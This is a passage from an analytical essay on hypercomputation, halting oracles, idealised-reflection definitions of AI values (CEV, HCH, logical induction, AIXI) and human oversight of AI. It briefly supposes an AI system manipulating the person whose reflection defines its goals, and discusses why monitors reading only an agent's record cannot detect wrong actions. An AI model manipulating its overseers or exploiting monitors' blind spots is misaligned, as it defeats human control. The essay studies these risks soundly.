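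The sixth value of the Busy Beaver function is too large to write out in decimal, so nobody could wait for the sixth interval to end. The first five values are already known, so the light would tell people nothing new. Ord (2024), in *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, conjectures that, as a law of physics, no directly measurable quantity can grow faster than this function. He called the evidence against hypercomputation weak in his 2002 survey, but now describes its impossibility as the default hypothesis in physics and computer science, though unproven.

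### Penrose's unknown physics

Penrose's proposal that brains use undiscovered, non-computable physics has no comparable design. He expects a theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity to explain the process. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that it takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Without equations, nobody can say which non-computable function the process computes, or how a brain would use it to tell whether a program stops. Nayebi calls such objections the "Argument by Physical Vagueness", and notes that they make a machine unlikely in the near future but do not rule it out.

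New physics could also be non-computable without helping anyone solve mathematical problems. Ord imagines a mineral whose rods all have the same non-computable length. Measuring one rod would help predict the lengths of the others, but that length might have no connection with halting or any other mathematical question.

*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) reasonably requires anyone who claims that nature goes beyond algorithms to show that a physical process depends on the solution to an undecidable problem. No proposed process has met this requirement. The paper attributes this to the Church–Turing thesis, but that reasoning is circular because a physical hypercomputer would be a counterexample to the physical version of the thesis. The lack of evidence for such a process is a better reason to doubt that one exists.

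### Why a random source does not help

Quantum mechanics already seems to provide non-computable sequences. Ord describes a device that monitors a series of unstable particles, each for one half-life, and flashes a light whenever one decays. Each particle has a 50 per cent chance of decaying in that time, so the pattern of flashes is like a series of fair coin tosses and is almost certainly non-computable.

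Giving a machine a fair coin to flip does not let it decide anything new. If a program with a fair coin has a better than even chance of answering each question correctly, an ordinary program can replace it. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved the stronger result that if a machine with a fair coin has any chance above zero of listing exactly the members of some set, an ordinary machine can list that set too.

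Suppose a program that tosses a coin had a 1 per cent chance of answering every halting question correctly. A theorem of probability implies that the successful sequences of tosses would be concentrated after particular openings. For some opening, perhaps a few thousand tosses long, the chance of success would be above 90 per cent. An ordinary program could contain that opening as fixed data, simulate every continuation, and give whichever answer had more than half of the total probability. It would then solve the halting problem without a coin, which is impossible, so the original chance of success must be zero.

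A biased coin can be different, because if its probability of heads were w, the number from the neural network, one could estimate w by counting heads and work out the answers from it. Finding the first 50 digits of w would take about 10^30 tosses. Davis's criticism applies again, because the answers would come from the bias rather than the randomness, and somebody would have had to set or discover that bias.

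### What a halting oracle would settle

Suppose someone had an oracle for the halting problem anyway. It would settle whether the engineer's software is safe, along with any other claim that a single counterexample could refute, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It could also determine whether a statement has a proof from given axioms, because a program can check all possible proofs in order and halt if it finds one that proves the statement.

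Harder questions would remain, such as whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. No single number can refute the claim that there are, since a gap after one pair never shows that no more pairs follow. The claim that a system will eventually answer every case has the same form. Etesi and Németi say that the oracle makes everything non-computable "less non-computable" by one unit. Semi-decidable questions become decidable, and some harder questions become semi-decidable. They add that no choice of physics could make every function computable. Any experiment has a finite description, so there are fewer experiments than functions, just as there are fewer programs than functions.

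### Why the enlarged system has its own halting problem

The proof of the halting theorem also works, with one small change, for programs that consult an oracle.

No program that consults the oracle can always correctly determine whether a given program, which may also consult the oracle, stops on a given input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. As before, someone could write a program D that, given its own text, runs H to find out whether D will stop and then does the opposite. Because D consults the oracle only when running H, it is one of the programs H is supposed to handle. But H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

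A stronger oracle could solve the halting problem for programs that use the first oracle, but not for programs that use the stronger oracle itself. Ord describes the resulting endless sequence of increasingly powerful machines.

This matters if a court puts the oracle inside its AI judge, because the judge is then a program that uses an oracle. Someone can design such a judge to give an unacceptable verdict only if another oracle-using program halts, and no inspector with the same oracle could assess every judge of this kind correctly. The robot guard would have a similar problem if anyone could buy a halting oracle, because the engineer could use one in her switch software.

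It would be better to keep the judge an ordinary program and use the oracle only to inspect it. The oracle could then determine whether the judge ever fails a computable standard, but the inspection would be only as reliable as the oracle, and somebody would have to know that the oracle works. People could still prove things about a particular judge that uses an oracle, provided they knew how the oracle behaved.

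### A box and a contradiction

Mathematicians base almost all of mathematics on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Nearly all mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent. Let Z be a program that lists everything provable from ZFC and stops if it finds a contradiction. Suppose a company sells a box that it says solves the halting problem, and a customer asks the box whether Z stops.

If the box prints "yes", the customer can run Z. If the answer is correct, Z will eventually stop, and anyone can then check the contradiction it found. The wait might be very long, but she can get a deadline by asking the box whether Z stops within a million steps, a billion steps and so on, until it prints "yes". If Z is still running after the deadline, she knows that the box is faulty.

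If the box prints "no", running Z cannot confirm the answer, because Z could always stop later. She cannot prove the answer within ZFC either. The answer means that ZFC is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. She could prove it in a stronger theory, but then she would have to trust that theory.

The mathematician Timothy Chow used a similar example in a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, also titled *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (Chow 2004). He asked what someone should learn from the box's "no". It might support the consistency of the axioms, or it might support the physical theory behind the box, since mathematicians expected that answer, or it might do neither. In a second post (2004), Chow imagined a sceptic who thinks that ZFC is inconsistent. The sceptic could take the "no" as an experiment that refutes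 the theory behind the box, and no further experiment would show whether the sceptic or the theory was right.

The same doubt applies to Etesi and Németi's observer. Their first example is the consistency of ZFC, which they say she could be sure of once she reached the inner horizon without seeing a flash. But she would be sure only if she already trusted the computer, the signal and the theory that predicted when the signal would arrive.

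### Whether testing could show that the box works

A crude imitation of the box could run each program for a trillion steps and print "no" if the program had not stopped by then. It would be wrong only about programs that stop after more than a trillion steps, so a customer could expose it with a program that counts to ten trillion and then stops. But the maker could improve the imitation, for example by making it search for proofs that a program will stop, and no finite series of tests can rule out every imitation.

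Suppose the customer has asked a million questions. A program can store those million answers and return "no" for every other question, so a computable function fits all her evidence. The same is true after any finite number of questions. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis argued that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from a non-computable one.

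This does not show that hypercomputers are impossible. Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, accepted that some unknown physical process might compute a non-computable function, and gave the black-hole idea as an example of the astounding development this would take. He thought the impossibility of checking counted against a hypercomputer's usefulness, not its existence. In the same debate, the philosopher Neil Tennant suggested that if nobody could know whether a device is a hypercomputer, there is no fact about whether it is one. That seems too strong, because each program either stops or does not, so there is a fact about whether the box is right each time, even if nobody finds out.

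Ord replied to Davis (2004) that the argument from finite testing proves too much. No finite set of sums shows that a pocket calculator adds correctly in every case, but people reasonably believe that it does. Chow had the same worry about his own argument. Ord thinks the real difficulty is that nobody can trace a hypercomputer's steps by hand, and I agree. Someone who doubts a calculator's answer to 34 × 27 can work it out on paper, but may have no way to check a hypercomputer's "no".

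According to Ord, people could still come to trust the box through physics. In *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, Ord (2004) asks whether Chow would reject a machine's answers if people had used and checked them for 1,000 years without finding an error, and if a physical theory that had been stable for just as long explained how the machine worked. In his survey, he adds that people similarly trust an ordinary computer because physics predicts that its parts will behave like those of an ideal Turing machine. Checking the box with a second machine would also depend on physics.

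Another participant, Piyush Kurur, objected that the theory would need testing. If it predicted that some physical constant encodes the answers to the halting problem, nobody could check all the digits. Koskensilta (2004) asked in reply why anyone should have to verify every prediction of a theory before accepting it. Scientists accept theories that have passed many tests, without verifying every prediction, and rely on them in new cases.

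A hypercomputer would depend on a physical theory holding in extreme conditions, where theories most often fail. Newtonian mechanics had passed a huge number of tests by the nineteenth century, nearly all at low speeds, but it is wrong near the speed of light. Classical general relativity has also passed every test so far, and it predicts that an observer inside a rotating black hole could see an endless computation finish. Borsten and Kim's objections come from combining general relativity with quantum theory, which is just as well tested. A theory could give good reasons to trust a hypercomputer, but only if people had tested the theory in conditions close to those in which the machine worked.

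Defenders also point out that nobody has proved hypercomputation impossible. Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir, whose criticism of Gandy's argument Nayebi discusses, hold that experiment, not logic, must settle whether real physics allows machines outside Gandy's axioms. According to *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025), there is little hope of proving that hypercomputing is contradictory. *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* quotes the logician Philip Welch's remark that such proofs may be "akin to proofs that fairies are logically impossible".

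Davis compared the search for hypercomputers to the search for perpetual motion, and in *more on Toby Ord* (2004) he asked whether Ord would be neutral about perpetual motion too. Ord (2004) replied that hypercomputation deserves study while the question is young, but that people should set it aside for a time if every proposal runs into endless difficulties. That was a sensible position in 2004. The proposals have fared badly since, and someone designing an AI system has no reason to count on a hypercomputer.

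### Whether the oracle would improve value judgement

The robot guard's case shows that a halting oracle could sometimes supply a morally decisive fact, but it could not supply the standard for moral judgement. To use the oracle, someone has to write a program whose halting or not halting answers the question, and nobody knows how to do this for whether a prison sentence is just. To write a program that searches for reasons against the sentence and halts when it finds a good enough one, people would already need a computable test of what makes a reason good enough.

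The oracle would probably help most with problems that are computable but slow. Suppose the agent that has to compare every ordered plan made from 20 possible actions has a program that gives each plan a whole-number score from 0 to 1,000. The agent could ask the oracle whether a search for a plan scoring above 500 would ever stop, then narrow the range. Ten questions would be enough to find the highest score. Another 63, each halving the set of plans that might achieve it, would identify the best plan. If the oracle answered quickly, the agent would have its plan almost at once instead of after centuries of computing.

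Finding the best of finitely many plans is computable, so a fast enough ordinary computer would do just as well. The agent would only need to know whether the oracle was right about plans of this size, not whether it was a true hypercomputer. The result would also depend entirely on the program that scored the plans. If that program ignored the interests of some of the people affected, the oracle would help the agent find the plan that was best for everyone else.

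## Values defined by a procedure that could never be run

A definition can refer to a hypercomputer even though nobody knows how to build one. Similarly, "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" specifies an exact number, although no computer will ever count that far. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses a comparison of this kind to explain a proposal that defines good judgement as the outcome of an enormous process of reflection. The AI system is an ordinary program that estimates the outcome and acts on its estimate, without ever running the process.

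The system then tries to meet a standard defined using unlimited computation, without needing unlimited computation itself. If this works, even a non-computable standard of value would not require a non-computable component. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI system's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

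### Coherent extrapolated volition

An early version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of someone choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. She picks box A because she thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who understood that she wanted the diamond would give her box B.

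Yudkowsky wanted an AI system to do something similar for humanity. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains that the system would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals, and would act on the wishes that converge. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the system as combining all the settled views that humanity might reach on reflection, then replacing its own code with whatever has the most coherent support among them.

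This is too vague to serve as a specification. It leaves open how much faster people would think, in what order they would learn things, and how much agreement counts as convergence.

### A person, a room and a computer

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, tried to give a definition that a mathematician would accept. The proposal of Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, has three steps:

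1. Describe a person mathematically. Researchers record someone's brain in detail, and the definition takes the person to be the simplest program that fits the recordings.
2. Describe an imaginary environment for that program, such as a quiet room with a computer that has no limits on speed or memory. The person can spend centuries there thinking about what is good, and can use the computer to run experiments or to simulate other people to talk to.
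3. Let U be whatever utility function the person finally settles on.

The AI system's goal is to make U as high as possible. Christiano offered this as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to AI control. *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment* names two later proposals in the same family, PreDCA and QACI.

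Even step 1 is non-computable in general, because no program can always find the simplest program that fits a given set of recordings. One can run all short programs in parallel and keep the shortest that has fitted so far, but a shorter one that is still running may fit later. The task is therefore limit-computable, meaning that the best candidate eventually stops changing, but no program can always tell when it has. Since nobody has to build the room, the definition could also put an oracle for the halting problem in it.

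### People who consult copies of themselves

Christiano later preferred a different definition, which he called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

If Hugh only passes each question on, nobody ever does any work, but he can instead split a hard question into easier ones. A commenter gives the example of a conjecture that Hugh could prove from three lemmas. Hugh puts each lemma to the machine, and the copy of him that receives it may split it again. The process ends once the pieces are small enough for a copy to answer unaided.

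If each copy has one day to think and may ask ten questions, a tree with ten levels contains 1,111,111,111 copies, which do about three million years of work between them. Christiano guessed that this might be enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he said most people were less optimistic. The commenter who had asked pointed out that one day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus, and each copy has to start afresh.

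In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger examined what the tree could do if its size were unlimited. He assumed that Hugh can reliably carry out any polynomial-time computation and that the machine imitates him perfectly. Hugh can then have the tree run a program far too long for him to follow. To find the symbol on a given square of a Turing machine's tape after a million steps, a copy needs only a few facts about the tape and the machine one step earlier, which other copies can supply. According to *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, short written messages are enough for the tree to solve every problem solvable in exponential time. If the messages may also contain pointers to texts of any length, the tree can answer every decidable question.

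The halting problem shows what happens beyond that point. Suppose each copy of Hugh receives a description of a running program. If the program has stopped, he answers "it stops". Otherwise he works out its next step, asks the machine about the program in that new state, and repeats the machine's answer. Every copy gives the right answer if the program eventually stops. If it runs forever, no copy ever sees it stop, and the definition is satisfied whether they all answer "it stops" or all answer "it never stops".

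One could add a rule that the answer is "it never stops" unless some copy sees the program stop. The endless tree would then define a solution to the halting problem, but no machine could carry it out. Without such a rule, HCH does not define an answer. Christiano accepted in the comments that there can be a class of solutions, and that someone has to rule out the bad ones. One commenter's example was a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer.

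### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

In the proof of the halting theorem, a program queries a source of answers about its own behaviour, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. HCH can lead to the same contradiction, since Hugh's answer may depend on the machine's prediction of that answer. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano (2015) described a "reflective oracle", which avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random.

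This oracle takes a program and a number p, and answers whether the program prints 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. If the program always prints 1 or 0, the oracle must answer "yes" when the probability is above p and "no" when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any probability.

Suppose a program D queries the oracle about whether D itself prints 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. D then prints 0 if the oracle answers "yes" and 1 if it answers "no". An oracle that always answered "yes" would be wrong because D would always print 0, and one that always answered "no" would be wrong because D would always print 1. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, D prints 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein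 and colleagues proved that a single oracle can meet the requirement for all such programs at once.

A reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle. It may give any answer about a program that never prints anything, so its answers do not reveal which programs run forever. But no program could replace it, because someone could write another program that calculates the replacement's chance of answering "yes" and then does the opposite. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable.

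Avoiding a contradiction helps a judge only modestly. If the engineer's software consulted a reflective oracle about the robot guard's decision and did the opposite of what the guard hoped, the guard's own questions to the oracle would have consistent answers, but those answers would be coin tosses. More than one oracle also satisfies the definition of a reflective oracle. A program that prints 1 exactly when the oracle predicts it will may or may not print 1, depending on the oracle, just as Hugh's copies could go either way.

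### Estimating an answer that nobody can compute

People can know a good deal about a number they will never calculate. For example, a simple formula gives the number of primes below 2^(2^100) to within about one part in 10^30, but it doesn't show whether that number is odd or even. Similarly, a system that tries to maximise U might be nearly certain that the person in the room would condemn torture but have no idea how that person would weigh art against sport.

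Such a system can still choose between plans. Suppose it assigns an 80 per cent probability to plan A scoring 70 under U, and a 20 per cent probability to plan A scoring 0 because the person would come to see it as a serious wrong. Plan B scores 60 either way. Plan A's expected score is 56, which is lower than B's, so the system chooses B or looks for more evidence about what the person would conclude.

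Ordinary probability theory does not explain where the 80 per cent should come from. It allows uncertainty about coins and weather, but requires certainty about anything that follows from what one already knows. A reasoner that followed it perfectly would have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2. U's definition also fixes what U turns out to be, so the system needs a way to be uncertain about mathematics.

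Demski's preferred method, logical induction, was designed for this purpose. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. Every day a slow process proves a few more theorems, and traders buy and sell at the current prices.

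Suppose the reasoner prices two claims at 80 cents each, one that a certain program prints 0 and the other that it prints 1. A trader who notices that they cannot both be true can sell one share of each for a total of $1.60 and will pay out at most $1. If the reasoner keeps making mistakes of this kind, the trader's profits will grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who uses a fast program and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

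Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an inductor, a program that meets this condition, and many useful properties follow from the condition. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of pi, the inductor learns to give each claim that a late digit is 7 a probability of about 10 per cent. If another program's outputs all fall within some range, the inductor learns the pattern in good time, often long before it could run that program on those inputs. For programs that never halt, it also learns to assign a low probability to their halting by any computable deadline, even when nobody can prove that they run forever.

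The price of each statement converges to $1 if the statement has a proof, to $0 if it has a refutation, and to a value strictly between the two if it has neither. No program can calculate these final prices in general, because they would separate all the provable statements from all the refutable ones, which no program can do. They are only limit-computable, so a price of 99 cents may still fall to 1 cent.

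If the person in the room eventually finishes, a proof could in principle list every step of the process, so a logical inductor would eventually assign the right value to U. However, this might take longer than the universe lasts. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical", because it wastes resources and the known bounds on how quickly it improves are poor. The market condition also allows any finite number of bad mistakes, so it doesn't rule out a mistake in an early, irreversible decision.

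### An ideal agent and its approximations

AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-studied example of an ideal that no machine can reach. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. It updates these weights as it observes more, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

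*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can behave exactly like AIXI. If one did, someone could design an environment that contained a copy of that program. The environment would give no reward as long as the agent did what the program would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first did anything else. AIXI would learn that its usual behaviour brought no reward. Because it assigns this environment some weight from the start, it would at some point expect more reward from deviating and would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program behaves exactly like AIXI.

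They also prove that AIXI in its original form is not even limit-computable, for two reasons. First, AIXI must pick an action with exactly the highest value, and finding out whether two actions are exactly tied is harder than finding out which is better when they differ. Checking for a tie is also unnecessary, because either action would do. Second, the original formula counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives 0.01 and leads to an endless future with no further rewards, an agent that follows the formula chooses the second action.

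Leike and Hutter change the formula to count every reward the agent receives, and let the agent choose any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. The resulting agent is limit-computable. If the agent knows its environment and a program can calculate that environment's probabilities, an ordinary program can choose actions within the margin. Leike's thesis on such agents, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes another limit-computable agent, whose choices become nearly optimal on average as it learns.

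Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that an ordinary Turing machine cannot approach anything beyond that level. This is a reason to limit the computing power available to the person in Christiano's room. If the person writes down a utility function that a program could calculate with a halting oracle, an ordinary program can at least approach it. With a stronger oracle, the person might choose values that no ordinary program could approach, however long it ran.

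AIXI receives a numerical reward at every step, so it can use experience to correct its mistakes about what earns reward. A system that maximises U lacks this advantage because it never receives any output from the imaginary room.

### Whether the definition picks out the person

The simplest program that fits recordings of a brain may not be a model of that brain. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, points out that if the laws of physics are short and deterministic, the shortest description of someone's behaviour may consist of those laws, which describe the whole universe. It would then be unclear how to extract the person from that description and put them in the room. If a far more powerful agent were simulating our world, the shortest program might describe that agent instead, and U would be whatever the agent wanted.

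More recordings would help detect ordinary errors, because two different models will usually predict different behaviour eventually. But they would not rule out a model that matches the person in every recording and differs from them only inside the room, because no recording can show how anyone behaves after centuries with an unlimited computer.

A defender can reply that the definition needs a good judge, not an exact replica. A model slightly more forgetful than the original might reach equally sound conclusions about ethics. This is reasonable if the errors are small and random, but the simulator's errors would be neither, so the reply does not answer the worry about the simulator.

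### Where the reflection might lead

Even a perfect model of a wise person might reach bad conclusions in the room. Centuries of near-solitude could make the model stagnate, slowly go mad or become someone whose opinions the original person would reject. In *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, a questioner raises the related worry that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and the status games they play. If so, whoever designs the room partly determines U.

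An AI system might also manipulate the person. The definition gives the AI system no way to send messages into the room, but the person could decide to simulate powerful AI systems there, perhaps including the one whose goal the person is choosing. That system would have a motive to persuade the person to choose a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

Christiano's main reply is that a careful person can foresee such dangers as well as his critics can. Such a person could simulate good company, take breaks, keep records of their earlier views, and put off risky experiments until they understood them. HCH avoids the problem of age because each copy of Hugh works for only a short time. But the copies pass messages to one another, so a persuasive mistake could spread through the tree as easily as an insight.

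In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines utility as how good he would judge a world to be after idealised reflection. *On the limits of idealized values* raises the deeper objection that, even if nothing goes wrong, such a process may not deserve the authority to define a person's values. One problem is circularity, because choosing between ways of reflecting already requires some view of what good reflection is. Another is indeterminacy, since if hearing the same arguments in a different order would lead someone to different values, nothing about the person settles which values are really theirs. A further problem is passivity, because someone who waits to discover their ideal self's verdict may be avoiding a decision that is theirs to make. The essay concludes that people can choose how much authority to give the outputs of various processes.

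That conclusion weakens the claim that U is the true standard of value, but it does not affect Christiano's more limited hope that U would not be terrible. Many people would trust a thoughtful friend who had centuries to think over a list of rules that a programmer wrote in a month, without believing that the friend's conclusions would be right by definition.

### Estimates that nobody can check

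Nobody can compare the system's estimate of U with U itself. Christiano notes the same difficulty in *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier text on his second definition. Developers cannot train a system on the scores the ideal HCH would give, because they cannot find out what those scores are.

A system can also estimate U poorly even when its definition of U is perfect. The definition could, for example, replace the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that identifies the recordings but from which nobody can feasibly recover them. U would still be the same function, because an unlimited computer could try every possible recording until it found the ones that matched. But a system that had only the definition could not even infer that torture is bad. Raw brain data might be almost as opaque to a system without a working model of people.

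The system could supplement the definition by reading what people have written about ethics, asking them questions, and learning how they change their minds. Language models already predict a good deal about what people would say on reflection. Learning from people in this way would improve the system's estimate of the procedure's result, but the estimate would then depend on the same fallible evidence that any other AI system would use.

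Christiano's practical alternative replaces the ideal machine with one that developers can train. A real person answers questions with the current system's help, the developers train the system to predict those answers, and the process repeats. Every prediction now has a real answer to match. But Christiano says he does not know whether the result would be as capable as the underlying prediction algorithm, or whether it would still reflect the person's judgement.

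A commenter on Hubinger's post points out that arguments for the safety of such schemes usually assume that training reaches its ideal end point, where the system answers extremely hard questions correctly. If no physical machine can reach that point, the arguments do not show that the machines people actually train are safe. Another commenter replies that knowing what would happen at the ideal is still useful, as with learning algorithms that provably find the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. Both are right, because a proof about the ideal can rule out a design whose ideal version would be bad, but it does not guarantee that an approximation of a good one is safe.

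Developers could test the estimates on shorter versions of the process. They could have the system predict what a volunteer will think about a moral question after a week of study, then compare the prediction with what the volunteer thinks a week later. Good predictions over weeks and months would be evidence that the system has an accurate model of how people reflect. But nobody can run the test for centuries of reflection with an unlimited computer, and the estimates matter most where that much thought would change the person's mind.

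## People as a source of judgement outside the machine

An AI system can ask people for their judgement now instead of predicting what they would conclude after centuries of thought. This is the most practical version of the proposal to add something beyond computation, because hypercomputers do not exist and European law already requires human oversight of some AI systems. But an argument for using a person as the non-computable component has to show that the person supplies answers no program could give. Most arguments for keeping people involved depend on people contributing something else.

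### Three ways of consulting a person

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses Turing's oracle machines to describe human oversight, with a person as the oracle. A question to the person counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The person may also be able to stop the program, but that does not make a question real.

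Their example is a program that plans a driver's route:

- **Monitoring.** The program presents one route, which the driver can accept or reject. It asks no real questions. In mathematical terms it computes a total function, meaning one that has an output for every input, and the driver can only prevent the output from taking effect.
- **One final decision.** The program presents several routes and the driver picks one. It asks a single real question and gives the answer as its output. This is a many-one reduction, which turns a whole problem into one question for the oracle.
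- **Repeated consultation.** The program asks where and when the driver wants to go, works out some possibilities, asks about the number of stops, and so on. This is a Turing reduction, in which a program may ask any number of questions and compute between them.

A machine can do more with an oracle if it can keep working after it gets an answer. Suppose an oracle answers "yes" exactly when a program stops, and we want a machine that answers "yes" exactly when a program runs forever. If the machine can work on the oracle's answer, it only has to reverse it. If it must pass the answer on unchanged, no way of choosing the question will work for every program.

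With people, the advantage of asking several small questions instead of one large one is mostly practical. A driver could pick one of 1,048,576 routes either by answering twenty yes-or-no questions or by choosing from a full list, but the list would be too long to read.

Chiodo and colleagues model a person as an oracle and ask what a machine could do with that person's help, whereas computability theorists usually start with a problem and ask which oracles would help to solve it. Their model does not assume that the person is right, would give the same answer twice, or does anything non-computable. If a program could calculate the person's answers, it could replace the person, and the combined system would compute only what an ordinary program can. Modelling people as oracles therefore does not support the claim that their judgement exceeds computation.

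### How human oversight fails

A person can be part of an AI system and still have no useful influence on it. Chiodo and colleagues divide the causes into faults in the machine, the workflow, the interface and the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Their main example involves nearly all five.

In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian, the first such death on record. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, during which the employee had only to watch. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software had no category for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, so it spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is roughly a human reaction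 time. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

Criminal and civil liability fell on the employee rather than on Uber. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a machine's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

Monitoring is especially likely to fail because the person gets bored or trusts the machine too much. If the person only makes the final decision, their judgement enters once and depends on what the interface shows them at that moment. Consulting them repeatedly gives them more chances to catch mistakes, but it is tiring, and many small questions can look like real participation while hardly changing the result.

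Chiodo and colleagues nevertheless favour repeated consultation where possible. Each question reveals something about what the program is doing, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. But responsibility becomes harder to assign. Investigators can identify a single decision a person made at the end, but after fifty exchanges they may be unable to tell which answer, or which computation between answers, led to the harm.

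They call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable, which may be too strong. If the program is deterministic and keeps a complete log, investigators can reduce the problem by changing one answer and rerunning the program. But the changed answer may lead the program to ask new questions, and nobody knows for certain how the person would have answered those.

Courts may not need to find a single cause to assign liability. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so the courts made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. A similar rule could divide liability between a company and the person who answered its system's questions.

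### A theorem about an opaque component

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) comes closer to claiming that judgement requires something beyond computation. McCann, of the company Mashin, describes its own system for running AI workflows, which has four basic operations: ordinary code, memory, calls to other programs, and "reason", which puts a question to a language model. McCann's "Necessity Theorem" is that no computable function can replace "reason" in every case.

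The paper presents 454 theorems that a proof checker has verified, but the Necessity Theorem is not among them. McCann proves it only on paper, roughly as follows:

1. Let C be the property of answering every factual question correctly.
2. By Rice's theorem, no program can always tell whether a given program has C.
3. Suppose some program f could do everything the "reason" operation has to do. Then f could tell whether any given program has C, by running it on test questions and judging the answers.
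4. This contradicts step 2, so there is no such f.

As it stands, the proof has two gaps. First, Rice's theorem applies only if at least one program has the property, and McCann concludes that none has C. If none does, a program that always answers "no" correctly decides whether any given program has C. Second, test questions cannot establish how a program would answer infinitely many others.

Both gaps are easy to repair. If f has C, then at least one program does, and one can ask f whether a given program has C, since that is a factual question. A shorter proof uses the fact that whether a given program stops is also a factual question, and no program answers every question of that kind correctly.

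The same limit applies to language models. McCann accepts that they are computable and that the theorem does not show hypercomputation to be necessary. Mashin's own system would fail if the "reason" operation had to answer every factual question correctly. If the operation only has to answer well most of the time, the theorem allows an ordinary program to do the job, as language models do.

McCann still claims that "architectural opacity" is necessary, meaning that the system must contain a part whose behaviour it cannot work out in advance. McCann reasons that a system able to analyse this part fully could decide properties that Rice's theorem proves undecidable. But the theorem rules out a method for analysing every program, and the system would need to analyse only one. Even if every good reasoning component were opaque, the opacity would not be what made it good, because a component that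 chose its answers by an obscure and useless method would be just as opaque. McCann adds that the system becomes more capable as the language model improves, without any change to the architecture, which suggests that the quality of the answers is what matters.

The only remaining support for calling the component "necessary" is the modest practical point that a system using a language model usually has to run the model to find out what it will answer. This is a good reason to put checks around the model, and most of McCann's verified theorems are about such checks. But it is no reason to think that the component must be a person or do anything a program cannot.

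### Two runs with the same record

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better argument for outside help, one that does not depend on computability. The paper examines when a monitor can tell from an AI system's own record whether the system has kept to its goal. The record includes every input, internal state, output and log that the system can read. An "anchor" is the paper's term for a point where outside information or standards enter the system.

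Suppose a company tells a coding agent to update service A. The agent can reach the service only through an alias, and a directory the agent cannot see determines which service the alias refers to. In one run the alias refers to service A, and in another it refers to service B. The agent sends the same commands and receives the same replies both times, so the two records are identical, even though the agent changed the wrong service in the second run.

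A monitor that reads only the record receives the same evidence in both cases, so it must give the same verdict and be wrong about one of them. Adding monitors that read the same record does not help.

The proof applies to any monitor, computable or not. An oracle for the halting problem would fail, and so would a wise person who had only the record. The monitor lacks information, such as authenticated proof of which service the alias refers to. With that information, an ordinary program can do the checking.

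The same is true of Li and colleagues' other example, references in scientific papers to works that do not exist. Such a reference can look normal, so someone who reads only the paper cannot detect it. Li and colleagues report that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a non-existent work. A program can find these references by searching the literature.

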